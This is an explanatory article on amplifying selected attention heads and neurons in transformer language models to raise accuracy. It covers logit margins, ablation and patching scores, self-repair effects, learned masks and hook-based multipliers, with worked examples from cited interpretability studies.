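# Amplifying identified components of language models to improve accuracy

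## What it means to amplify a component of a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes text and gives a probability to every word or word-piece that could come next. Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network in which many small parts each compute something and the network adds up the results. Amplifying one of these parts, or components, means multiplying its output by a number greater than 1 and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Researchers do this to trained models, mostly in the hope of getting more correct answers with little effort. For example, if a model often gets sums wrong, they look for the components that contribute to right answers and amplify them.

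### How a transformer produces the next token

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research relies on, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding table converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers.

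Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block (MLP). Each block computes an output from the vector it receives and adds that output to the vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers, and all layers pass information to later ones through it.

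Attention blocks move information between tokens. Each block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes a "value" vector from the residual stream at each token, takes a weighted average of these vectors, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current token. The weights in the average are the head's attention pattern. Programmers usually write the block as one large matrix operation over all heads, but Elhage and colleagues showed that this is mathematically equivalent to running each head separately and adding the results. A researcher can therefore amplify one head without changing the others in the block.

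Feed-forward blocks work on one token at a time, and their units are neurons. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of methods for changing models from the inside, describes a neuron as a pair of weight vectors. The first determines how strongly the neuron activates on a given input, and the second is the vector that the neuron adds to the stream, in proportion to its activation. Some newer models, known as mixture-of-experts models, have many alternative feed-forward blocks in each layer, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token.

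After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size (the normalisation step) and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. For a question with one correct and one wrong candidate, the logit margin m is the correct token's logit minus the wrong one's. The probability of the correct token is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), which is one half when the margin is zero.

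### The multiplier

Each component c of the model adds a vector h_c to the residual stream. Amplification replaces h_c with g × h_c, where g is the multiplier. This is the same as leaving h_c unchanged and adding (g − 1) × h_c to the stream. A multiplier of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the component's contribution, and a negative number reverses its direction.

The effect on the answer follows from the fact that the stream is a sum. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define a component's direct effect as the part of the correct token's logit that comes straight from that component's output, without passing through anything later. The same definition works for the margin. Call a component's direct contribution to the margin d_c. If one holds the normalisation factor at its original value, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*,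 do when they measure the contribution of each layer, then the contributions add up to the whole margin, apart from any constant bias terms. So the direct effect of amplifying one component is:

new margin = m + (g − 1) × d_c

Suppose a model chooses wrongly between two answers, with a margin of −0.4. One attention head contributes +0.5 to that margin, so the other components together contribute −0.9. The table shows what different multipliers on the head would do.

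| Multiplier g | Margin | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (head removed) | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| 1 (unchanged) | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | +0.1 | 0.52 |
| 3 | +0.6 | 0.65 |

Doubling the head's output changes the answer to the correct one. The change happens once the multiplier g exceeds 1 − m/d_c, which is 1.8 here. Increasing g towards that threshold raises the probability of the correct token but leaves the answer wrong, so a rise in probability is not evidence of a rise in accuracy. When there are more than two possible answers, amplifying the head may also raise a third token above both candidates.

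The sign of d_c matters as much as its size, and it can change from one question to the next. On a second question, the model might be correct with a margin of +0.3 while the same head contributes −0.4. Doubling that contribution lowers the margin to −0.1 and makes the answer wrong. Over a test, the gain in accuracy is the number of answers that change from wrong to correct minus the number that change from correct to wrong, divided by the number of questions.

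Notation for the multiplier varies between papers. Zhang and colleagues call it α and class scaling as one form of "amplitude manipulation", along with setting a component to zero or replacing its output. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, write it as 1 + βα, where training sets a separate α for each place in the model and β is a strength shared by all of them. They contrast this with adding a learned vector at the same places, which can change both the length and the direction of the activation, whereas a multiplier can only lengthen, shorten or reverse it. Multipliers also require far fewer numbers. For a 19-token prompt in the largest GPT-2, with one intervention per layer and token, scaling takes 912 numbers and adding vectors takes 1,459,200.

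The effect also depends on where inside a component the multiplier goes. Doubling a head's value vectors has the same result as doubling its output, because the output is linear in the value vectors once the attention pattern is fixed. Doubling the vectors from which the head computes its attention pattern sharpens the pattern, so the head draws more heavily on the tokens that already had the most weight, and the formula above no longer applies. For a neuron, the multiplier belongs after the activation function, because doubling a neuron's input does not generally double its output.

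### What the simple sum leaves out

The formula gives only the direct effect of amplifying a component. Every layer after that component receives a changed residual stream and may compute something different. The total effect includes these changes, so it can be larger or smaller than the direct effect, or opposite in sign.

The best evidence on how later layers respond comes from removing components. McGrath and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and replaced the output of single attention layers with outputs from other prompts. When they did this to layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer, which partly offset the change. Some later feed-forward layers had been making the answer less likely, and this effect weakened once the attention layer's contribution was gone. Rushing and Nanda found similar compensation for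 individual heads across several families of models. In their example, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the correct logit by only 0.2, because later components restore the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied widely from token to token, and it sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so that removing a head that seemed helpful improved the prediction.

None of these experiments amplified a component. A reasonable guess is that compensation also occurs when a component is amplified, particularly where later feed-forward layers push harder against a stronger signal, but this needs a separate test. If compensation occurred at the same rate in the worked example, the later layers would cancel 0.3 of the 0.5 that doubling adds, leaving the margin at −0.2 and the answer still wrong.

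Amplifying a head can also help indirectly. Many heads don't write the answer themselves and only supply information that a later head uses to find it. Their direct contribution is close to zero, so the formula would predict that amplifying them has no effect, even though the effect may be large.

Normalisation is the other omission. The final step divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to the stream's length. Amplifying a component that points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream makes the stream longer, so S rises to a new value S′. Rushing and Nanda derived the resulting change in a logit for the case of removal, and the same algebra for amplification in the last layer gives:

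new margin = (S/S′) × (m + (g − 1) × d_c)

Bias terms aside, the final normalisation rescales the margin without changing its sign. If S grew by a quarter in the worked example, the margin after doubling would be 0.08 instead of 0.1, and the answer would still flip. Normalisation earlier in the model matters more. As Elhage and colleagues note, a transformer normalises the stream every time a layer reads from it. A component with a large multiplier therefore takes up a larger share of what each later layer receives, leaving a smaller share for everything else in the stream. This alone is reason to expect very large multipliers to do damage.

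### The hypothesis that the ability is there but too weak

Amplification makes sense as a way to raise accuracy only if the model already contains a computation that leads to the right answer and that computation has too little influence on the output. Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026) state this premise in *Selective Neuron Amplification*. They say that GPT-2 fails at arithmetic partly because the responsible circuits, small sets of components that together carry out a task, do not activate consistently. They add that scaling cannot recover a relevant representation that does not exist. A component that contributes nothing towards the correct token has a d_c of zero, which remains zero at any scaling factor.

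Their evidence for the hypothesis is suggestive at most. They multiplied selected neurons in GPT-2 on 12 tasks and found that the tasks with the lowest initial probability for the correct token gained the most. That probability rose by an average of 27.85% of its starting value when it began below 0.07, but rarely by more than 7% when it began above 0.10. They conclude that confident circuits are saturated and unconfident ones have room to grow. But softmax would produce part of this pattern under any intervention that raises the correct token's logit. Adding 0.25 to that logit raises a probability of 0.01 by 28% of its value and a probability of 0.50 by only 12%. The absolute changes are also small. The arithmetic tasks began between 0.003 and 0.026, and even the largest gain in the study, 70.3%, would raise 0.026 to only about 0.044.

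A low starting probability also cannot show whether the model has a weak but sound method for the task or no method at all, since it is consistent with both. A flipped answer is ambiguous too, because a component that favours the same reply on every question, say "yes", has a positive d_c wherever "yes" is correct. To fit the hypothesis, a component must favour the correct answer even as that answer changes from question to question.

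*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provides a more convincing case. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Medium short descriptions of three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one of them. The model always named one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The same model was almost perfect at working out which of two people receives a gift, a task on which it relied on "inhibition" heads that steer later heads away from the wrong names. Those heads were also active on the colour task, but they spread their signal over all the colours and so did not rule any out. Correcting the behaviour of four heads raised accuracy on the colour task to 93.7%.

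The model therefore had the components it needed but used them badly. However, the repair changed where the heads attend, and it relied on knowing which colours were wrong. Multiplying the output of the same heads would have made it stronger without correcting where they attend, so amplification does not address every reason an ability goes unused.

### Early work

The methods behind amplification began as tools for explanation. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias with a technique from medical statistics, where a drug may act on a patient directly or through an intermediate cause. They treated heads and neurons as the intermediate causes. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%; with "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%. To find which components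 were responsible for the difference, they kept the original sentence and set one component at a time to the value it takes on the altered sentence, a procedure now known as activation patching. In the smallest standard GPT-2, on sentences that depend on what a pronoun refers to, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them. This concentration matters for amplification because there would be little point in choosing components to amplify if the effect were spread evenly over the network.

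In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) amplified neurons in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They looked for the neurons behind single facts, such as the capital of Ireland, and found about four per fact. Setting those neurons to zero cut the probability of the correct word by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. The drop is less surprising than the rise, because they had selected neurons by how the probability changes as each neuron's activation increases from zero to its normal value, and doubling goes beyond that range. Doubling neurons chosen only for being highly active lowered the probability by 1.27%, so a strongly active neuron is not necessarily a useful one.

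Two years later, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, scaled the output of a single attention head. Their prompts stated a false capital and then asked for the capital, so the prompt contradicted what the model had learned in training. In Pythia-1.4b, a small open model, a multiplier of −0.7 on one head made the model repeat the false capital 88% of the time. This multiplier controlled the answer by reversing the head's output, not by amplifying it. Amplifying heads worked less well, and getting the model to give the true capital was harder than getting it to repeat the false one.

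*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), a study of ordinary training, did the most to link amplification with better performance. In its task, a model reads what is in each of seven boxes and must recall the contents of one. Llama-7B scored 0.66, and versions of it trained further on arithmetic, a seemingly unrelated skill, scored 0.82. Prakash and colleagues identified 72 heads that reproduced the original model's full score on their own. When they ran the same 72 heads in isolation inside the arithmetic-trained models, the heads scored 0.72 and 0.73, more than the whole original model, while random sets of 72 heads scored about zero. On that measure, the original circuit accounts for about two-fifths of the improvement. The rest depended on components that the original circuit did not use, and a new search of the arithmetic-trained models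 found larger circuits, of 175 heads, that included them.

If training improves a model partly by strengthening circuits it already has, one might find those circuits and strengthen them on purpose. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same first author, starts from that reasoning. It also assumes that several mechanisms compete inside a model and that some of them only contribute noise. On that view, a model can have a workable method for a mathematics problem and still answer wrongly because its other parts outweigh that method, as happens to the head in the worked example, with +0.5 against −0.9.

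## Finding the components to amplify

Strengthening a mechanism requires knowing which components belong to it, and there are too many candidates to guess. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for a single 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model.

The direct contribution d_c from the worked example is the score that takes the least compute, because one run of the model gives it for every component. But it misses components that act only through later ones, including everything computed at tokens before the last. Most methods therefore change a component and measure how the output changes.

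### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how far the logit margin falls. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, mean ablation with its average over many prompts, and resample ablation with its value on an unrelated prompt. Each component needs a separate run on each prompt, which is practical for a few hundred heads but not for millions of neurons.

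Zero ablation is the most common and most disruptive choice. It reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation enlarges every other component's contribution. Rushing and Nanda measured this for one head in the small model Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head contributed most. The normalisation factor fell on 100% of tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation. For another head, followed only by the normalisation, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it, so a researcher relying on the change in logit would classify a helpful head as harmful. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

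### Activation patching in both directions

Activation patching, the method that Vig and colleagues used on gender bias, isolates the information that differs between two chosen prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure in three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store every component's output.
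2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the answer.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again with one component's output replaced by its stored clean value, and measure how far the answer moves back towards "Paris".

This direction, denoising, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising instead puts a corrupted value into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, noising one of them has no effect, while denoising either one restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, noising either one impairs the answer, while denoising only one does little to restore it.

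This method also takes one run per component for each pair of prompts, and its results depend partly on how the prompt is corrupted. Some researchers add random noise to the key words instead of swapping them for similar words. For factual recall in the largest GPT-2, Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect in the feed-forward layers was two to five times as high with noise as with word swaps. On sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the model should answer "Mary", noise also made a head that helps with the task look harmful. They suspect that noise produces inputs unlike anything the model normally processes, and they recommend swaps.

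The measure of success also affects which components patching finds. Two heads in GPT-2 Small work against the correct name in these sentences. With word swaps, patching detected both when it measured the logit margin, but only one when it measured the probability of the correct name. A probability already close to zero can't fall much further, so measuring it can miss harmful components. Missing them is a serious problem for amplification. Even with the margin, patching found only one of the three "name-mover" heads that copy the correct name to the output.

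### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all the patching effects at once with calculus. For a component with output h_clean on the clean prompt and h_corrupt on the corrupted one, the estimated change in the margin m is:

estimate = (h_corrupt − h_clean) · ∂m/∂h_clean

The last term is the gradient, the rate at which the margin changes as each number in the component's output changes. Two forward runs and one backward run produce the estimate for every component. If the corrupted value is a vector of zeros, the estimate becomes minus the gradient times the activation, which estimates the effect of zero ablation.

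Kramár and colleagues identified two ways the estimate misses important components. In saturation, a head's attention is already almost all on one token, so a small change has almost no effect although a large one would. In cancellation, a component's direct and indirect effects are nearly equal and opposite, so a small error in one of them can make the estimated total far too small. Their improved version, AtP\*, handles saturation by recomputing the attention weights exactly. For cancellation, it blocks the gradient through each layer in turn and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates, which requires one backward run per layer. They then check the highest-ranked components with real patching, which removes false positives with little extra computation.

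Anyone who uses this method to choose components to amplify should keep the sign of each effect. Kramár and colleagues rank components by the absolute size of their effects because they want to find the ones that matter, whether they help or hurt. They take absolute values before averaging over prompts, so a head that helps on half the questions and does equal harm on the other half would rank near the top.

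### Why a removal score is not an amplification score

Let F(g) be the logit margin when the component's multiplier is g. The unchanged model has margin F(1), and three different quantities are easy to confuse:

- Zero ablation measures F(1) − F(0).
- The gradient times the activation is F′(1), the slope of F at the unchanged model.
- Amplification produces F(g) − F(1) for some g above 1.

The slope follows from the chain rule. The component's output is g × h, so a small increase in g changes the output by h times the increase, and the margin by h · ∂m/∂h times the increase. Ablation gives the average slope of F between 0 and 1, which is F(1) − F(0). Doubling gives the average slope between 1 and 2, a range which ablation does not test.

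If F is a straight line, the three agree and any of them will do. This is the case for a component's direct effect with the normalisation held fixed. Once later layers respond, F can bend. Suppose that a head adds 0.5g to a margin that would otherwise be −0.2, and that a later neuron pushes back once the head's signal passes a threshold T:

F(g) = −0.2 + 0.5g − 1.5 × max(0, g − T)

| Multiplier g | Margin with T = 0.9 | Margin with T = 1.2 |
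|---|---|---|
| 0 (head removed) | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 1 (unchanged) | +0.15 | +0.30 |
| 1.2 | −0.05 | +0.40 |
| 1.5 | −0.35 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.85 | −0.40 |

In both columns, the unchanged model is right, but removing or doubling the head makes it wrong. The ablation scores are +0.35 and +0.50, so a ranking by ablation would select this head for amplification in both cases. With T = 0.9, the slope at g = 1 is −1.0, which correctly indicates that any increase would hurt. With T = 1.2, the slope is +0.5, and a multiplier of 1.2 does help, but the slope cannot show that a multiplier of 2 is too large.

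The slope is therefore the better guide for a small increase, and neither score is reliable for a large one. Attribution patching may give a saturated component a gradient score near zero even though ablating it would have a large effect. This is a failure if the goal is to predict the effect of ablation, but the score correctly predicts that turning the component up slightly will do little.

The simplest remedy is to measure F(g) directly. Running a model with a head's multiplier set to 1.5 takes the same compute as running it with the multiplier set to 0. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so testing each at three multipliers takes 1,152 runs per prompt. For neurons, a researcher can first rank them by signed slope, then measure F(g) for the top few hundred.

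### How self-repair distorts the scores

Ablation scores can also understate a component's importance because later layers compensate for its loss. McGrath and colleagues named this self-repair the Hydra effect. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the model across 1,209 factual prompts, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the lost logit.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that scoring heads one at a time would underestimate both the name-mover heads in GPT-2 Small and their backups. Removing all three name-mover heads changed a margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads took over. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

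The remedy is to measure each head's ablation effect twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and to rank heads by how much the effect grows. This score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation and 67% for the best score taken from the intact model. The method needs the main heads as an input, so it can complete a partly identified circuit but not find one from scratch. It is also less useful for choosing what to amplify than for explaining the circuit, because a backup head that contributes almost nothing in the intact model will still contribute almost nothing when its output is doubled.

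The effect of self-repair on amplification depends on how the compensation works. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds x to a logit while a later one, responding to it, subtracts 0.7x. Ablating the first component lowers the logit by only 0.3x. Doubling it raises the logit by only 0.3x as well, since the later component subtracts twice as much. The ablation score therefore predicts the gain from doubling accurately, while the direct contribution greatly overestimates it. If the later component is instead a backup that adds 0.7x only when the first one is missing, ablation still lowers the logit by 0.3x, but doubling raises it by the full x because the backup stays inactive. The ablation score then underestimates the gain by 70%.

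*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on which mechanism is at work. The study asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. It then moved those neurons in steps from their normal value (a dose of +1), through the midpoint between true and false statements (0), to the value for the opposite answer (−1). The contributions of most later units changed linearly with the dose. Of 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were "counterweights" that opposed the signal even before the intervention. On this account, later units stop opposing the signal after an ablation, and nothing new switches on.

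Ahmad and colleagues tested no dose above +1, so it is unclear whether the straight line continues there. If it does, counterweights would resist amplification in proportion, and ablation scores would carry over reasonably well. But the response levelled off past −1. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) similarly reports that as ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M were ablated one after another, the heads that suppress copying weakened until almost no suppression remained. Suppression can fall only to zero but may have much more room to grow, so there is no reason to expect symmetrical compensation.

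The closest anyone has come to testing amplification is a small experiment by Rushing and Nanda. They tripled an attention head's output and added it to the residual stream that the same head reads. Some heads then contributed less to the correct token and others contributed more. However, adding to a head's input is not the same as amplifying the head.

Multiplying a component's whole output causes another problem whenever that output has an offset. For example, if a neuron's activation is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, the midpoint is 2. Doubling the activation gives 6 on true statements, a much stronger signal for "true", but it gives 2 on false statements, which is exactly the midpoint and no longer evidence for "false". Accuracy may therefore rise on true statements and fall on false ones. Multiplying only the deviation from the midpoint avoids this, because a multiplier of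 2 then gives 4 on true statements and 0 on false ones.

### Learned masks and Causal Head Gating

All the scores so far treat components one at a time. A learned mask instead assigns every component an adjustable number, usually between 0 and 1, and all the numbers are trained together while the model's own weights stay fixed. This requires a short training run, whose length depends little on the number of components. But the result describes a combination of components, and several different combinations may work equally well.

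Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, apply this to attention heads. Each head's output is multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the gates to make the correct text more likely. A gate near 1 is ambiguous at this point, because the head may be useful or may simply make no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore continue the training twice from the same starting point, once with a mild pressure that pushes gates towards 1 and once with a pressure towards 0. The pair of results determines the label:

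- A **facilitating** head keeps a high gate even under pressure towards 0.
- An **interfering** head keeps a low gate even under pressure towards 1.
- An **irrelevant** head follows the pressure in both cases.

The labels correctly predicted the effects of ablation. Switching off facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, switching off interfering heads made it more likely, and switching off irrelevant heads changed little. But the labels varied a lot when Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random seeds on four Llama 3 models. The table gives the range across the four models.

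| Task | Facilitating in all 10 runs | Facilitating in at least one run | Interfering in all 10 runs | Interfering in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% of heads | 68–73% | 0–0.2% | 51–59% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% | 0–0.6% | 22–56% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% | 0.1–1.3% | 14–47% |

Agreement across all ten runs is a strict requirement, because a head with a 90% chance of the label in each independent run would meet it only about a third of the time. Even so, the gap is too wide for strictness alone to explain. Nam and colleagues conclude that models contain several overlapping circuits, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. Many heads recur across runs for mathematics, but very few do for syntax. Someone choosing heads to amplify should run the procedure several times and keep the ones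 that recur.

Because the gates cannot exceed 1, a facilitating label shows that a head is worth keeping, but not whether amplifying it would help. Training also sets each gate while many other heads are partly switched off, and a head that is vital in that reduced model may be redundant in the full one. Constructive Circuit Amplification avoids the first limit by doubling the selected components while it trains the mask that selects them.

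### Multi-component causal tracing

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, use a learned mask to find the set of components that together have the largest effect on a chosen measure. Testing every possible set is out of the question, because the number of sets grows exponentially when the set size is a fixed share of the model. They relax the yes-or-no choice for component i to a number m_i between 0 and 1, which mixes its current output with its output on a contrasting prompt:

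new output = (1 − m_i) × current output + m_i × contrasting output

Training then minimises the following, where ℓ is the effect on the chosen measure:

1/(1 + ℓ) + λ₁ × Σ m_i + λ₂ × Σ m_i(1 − m_i)

The first term falls as the effect grows, and the fraction keeps it in a manageable range when ℓ becomes very large. The λ₁ penalty increases with each component in use, which keeps the set small. The λ₂ penalty is largest at m_i = 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1, so it pushes each value toward 0 or 1. Both penalties start low and increase during training, so the search can try different components before settling on a set. At the end, the components with m_i above 0.5 form the set. An older learned mask, Desiderata-based Component Masking, has no penalty for intermediate values. Yan and colleagues found that it left many values near 0.5, where rounding can change the result substantially.

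To support searching for components jointly, they measured how pairs of components interact. For each pair, they computed the effect of changing both components minus the sum of the effects of changing each alone. This difference would be zero if the effects simply added up. It ranged from about −0.0004 to +0.005 for pairs of heads in three layers of GPT-2 Small, and from about −37 to +11 for pairs of whole feed-forward layers.

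Part of that second range may come from the measure rather than the model. The measure is the relative change in a ratio of two probabilities, and effects that add in the logits multiply in that ratio. Suppose that two layers each make the ratio four times as large and don't interact. Each scores 3 alone, but the pair scores 15, which is 9 more than the sum of their separate scores, even though their effects on the logit margin add exactly. The same arithmetic could explain some of the near-exponential growth that Yan and colleagues report as they add neurons. The 1.9-fold damage that Gong and colleagues measured is firmer evidence that joint effects differ from the sum of single effects.

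The search performed well. Yan and colleagues compared it with top-k, which scores each component alone and keeps the highest-scoring ones, and with greedy search, which adds one component at a time and retests the others after each addition. The table shows the effect on a gender-bias measure when each method could choose 10% or 40% of the attention heads.

| Model | Method | Effect with 10% of heads | Effect with 40% of heads | Minutes |
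|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Top-k | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.76 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Greedy | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357.28 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Learned mask | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.56 |
| GPT-2 XL | Top-k | 0.155 | 0.188 | 29.38 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned mask | 0.159 | 0.212 | 3.45 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Top-k | 0.450 | 0.366 | 10.31 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Learned mask | 0.366 | 2.449 | 1.90 |

On GPT-2 Medium, the learned mask came close to greedy search in 1/229 of the time. Its advantage over top-k was small for small sets and grew with the size of the set. On Llama-3.2-1B, top-k did better with 10% of the heads but got worse as it added more, which suggests that heads with good individual scores interfered with each other. The learned mask also has settings to tune, and top-k was faster on the smallest models.

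The procedure finds sets of components that strongly influence an output when their activations are replaced with those from another prompt. This does not raise accuracy, and a set can be influential because it carries a bias or an error. In the head experiments, Yan and colleagues also replaced the attention weights, which determine how much a head attends to each token, whereas amplification usually multiplies the head's output. The sets are candidates for amplification and still need to be tested with multipliers above 1.

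### Choices a practitioner has to make

**Unit size.** Kramár and colleagues advise gradient methods for small units such as neurons and heads, whose effects are closer to linear, and ordinary patching for whole layers. When Yan and colleagues pooled heads with individual feed-forward units, the search chose almost only feed-forward units, which were far more numerous and had a stronger combined effect. They solved this by treating each feed-forward block as one component. On a task with simple sums, a set of ten components in Llama-13B then contained eight heads and two blocks. Larger units are easier to search but serve more functions, so amplifying them is more likely to change something unintended.

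**Contrast data.** The contrast between prompts determines what a search can find. Given "x = 5, y = 2, x + y =", changing the 5 to a 4 picks out components that carry the value, while changing the plus to a minus picks out components that carry the operation. Heads found with one style of prompt may also be the wrong ones for another. Nam and colleagues trained gates to disable a model's response to written instructions while preserving its ability to learn from examples. When they tested the gates on turning singular nouns into plurals, a task they had left out of the training, accuracy fell from 98% to 92% with examples in the prompt and from 98% to 0% with an instruction. It also helps to score components on unrelated text and discard those that rank highly there too. MathNeuro, a method for finding the weights that matter for mathematics, does this.

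**Token position.** Patching can target one token, such as the last word of a name, but most amplification applies the same multiplier at every token. Scores should match the intervention, so for a multiplier that acts everywhere, the correct slope is the signed sum of gradient times activation over all positions. A head can score high at the final token and still have a negative total if it does harm at earlier ones.

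**Number of components.** A ranking doesn't determine how many components to amplify. Adding them one by one in order of their individual scores can lower the result, as it did in Llama-3.2-1B, so the components need to be tested together, at the multiplier that will be used. Trying more set sizes and multipliers makes it more likely that one combination does well by luck. The final test therefore needs different questions from those used to choose the size and multiplier, and a comparison with random sets of the same size is necessary to show that the search helped.

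## Multiplying the outputs of heads and neurons while the model runs

The simplest way to amplify a set of components is to change their outputs during a forward pass, the single run of the model that produces the next token. This leaves the stored weights unchanged, so a researcher can restore the original model exactly by switching the intervention off, and can try thousands of settings on one copy.

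### The procedure

Software for running neural networks lets a programmer attach a hook, a small function that receives an intermediate result during the forward pass and can return a changed version. The work then goes as follows:

1. Choose the place to intercept. For an attention head, this is the point after the head has averaged its value vectors and before the output matrix combines all the heads. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector at this point has 1,024 numbers, and each of the layer's 16 heads fills a block of 64. For a neuron, the right place is just after the activation function.
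2. Multiply the chosen numbers by g and return the rest unchanged.
3. Let the forward pass continue. Later layers read the changed residual stream. If the hook also amplifies a head in a later layer, it multiplies whatever that head now computes, which may differ from its original output.
4. Check the hook. A multiplier of 1 must reproduce the original logits, and a multiplier of 0 must give the same result as zero ablation.
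5. Sweep the layer, the number of components and the multiplier, and score each setting on validation questions that played no part in selecting the components.
6. Fix the best setting and run it once on held-out data, alongside the unchanged model.

The sweep takes most of the compute. Trying 24 layers, four set sizes and five multipliers means 480 settings, and testing each on 200 validation questions requires 96,000 answers. Searching a coarse grid first, then a finer one around the best region, requires far fewer.

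A hook in the wrong place amplifies something other than the chosen neurons. Akhtar's *Selective Neuron Amplification* describes the hook as sitting at the output of the feed-forward block. In GPT-2 Medium, that output has 1,024 numbers, while the block has 4,096 neurons. Multiplying ten of the output numbers would not amplify ten neurons, because every neuron in the block contributes to each number. Anyone repeating the experiment should check whether the code multiplies neurons or output numbers.

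For long answers, it also matters whether the hook stays on while the model writes. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) learns multipliers for attention heads and applies them only while the model reads the prompt. The effect outlasts the prompt because the model stores keys and values for the prompt's tokens and uses them for every later token. Applying the multipliers only during the prompt keeps the added delay small, at 202 milliseconds per answer against 197 for the unchanged models. But no later layer reads the output of a head in the last layer, so amplifying that head only during the prompt can directly affect only the first token of the answer.

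### Learning the multipliers instead of searching for them

Searching a grid of values becomes impractical when each component has its own multiplier. Stoehr and colleagues instead use gradient descent to train multipliers of the form 1 + βα, where α is specific to each place in the model and β is a strength that all places share. Changing the sign of β reverses the intervention. They wanted the model to prefer the correct token at β = +1 and the wrong one at β = −1, with few side effects and few changed places.

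Let m₊ and m₋ be the logit margins at those two strengths, and let k be the lead that the preferred token must have. In this notation, training minimises the following, with all but the last term averaged over the prompts:

max(0, k − m₊) + max(0, k + m₋) + λ_F × (D₊ + D₋) + λ_M × Σ|α|

The first two terms are zero once the answer has flipped in both directions with the required lead. D₊ and D₋ are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far the next-token probabilities have moved from those of the unchanged model. The last term penalises every α in proportion to its size, which pushes most of them towards zero and leaves those places unchanged. The weights λ_F and λ_M set how much side effects and sparsity count.

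The terms conflict because D covers all tokens, including the two candidate answers. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.4 and the wrong one 0.6, and the intervention only swaps these two values, D is about 0.08, even though the swap is the intended change. To measure only unintended changes, a researcher should leave the candidate answers out of the calculation.

Stoehr and colleagues compared multipliers with added vectors on two artificial tasks in GPT-2 Small. In one, the prompt states a false capital and then asks for the true one. In the other, the model has to identify who receives an object. They trained both kinds of intervention with many values of k, λ_F and λ_M and kept the settings that no other setting beat on both of two measures. About half of these settings used multipliers when the measures were effectiveness and side effects, and about 85% did when the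 measures were effectiveness and sparsity. The added vectors were generally more effective on the training prompts but lost much of that advantage on test prompts, probably because they have many more parameters.

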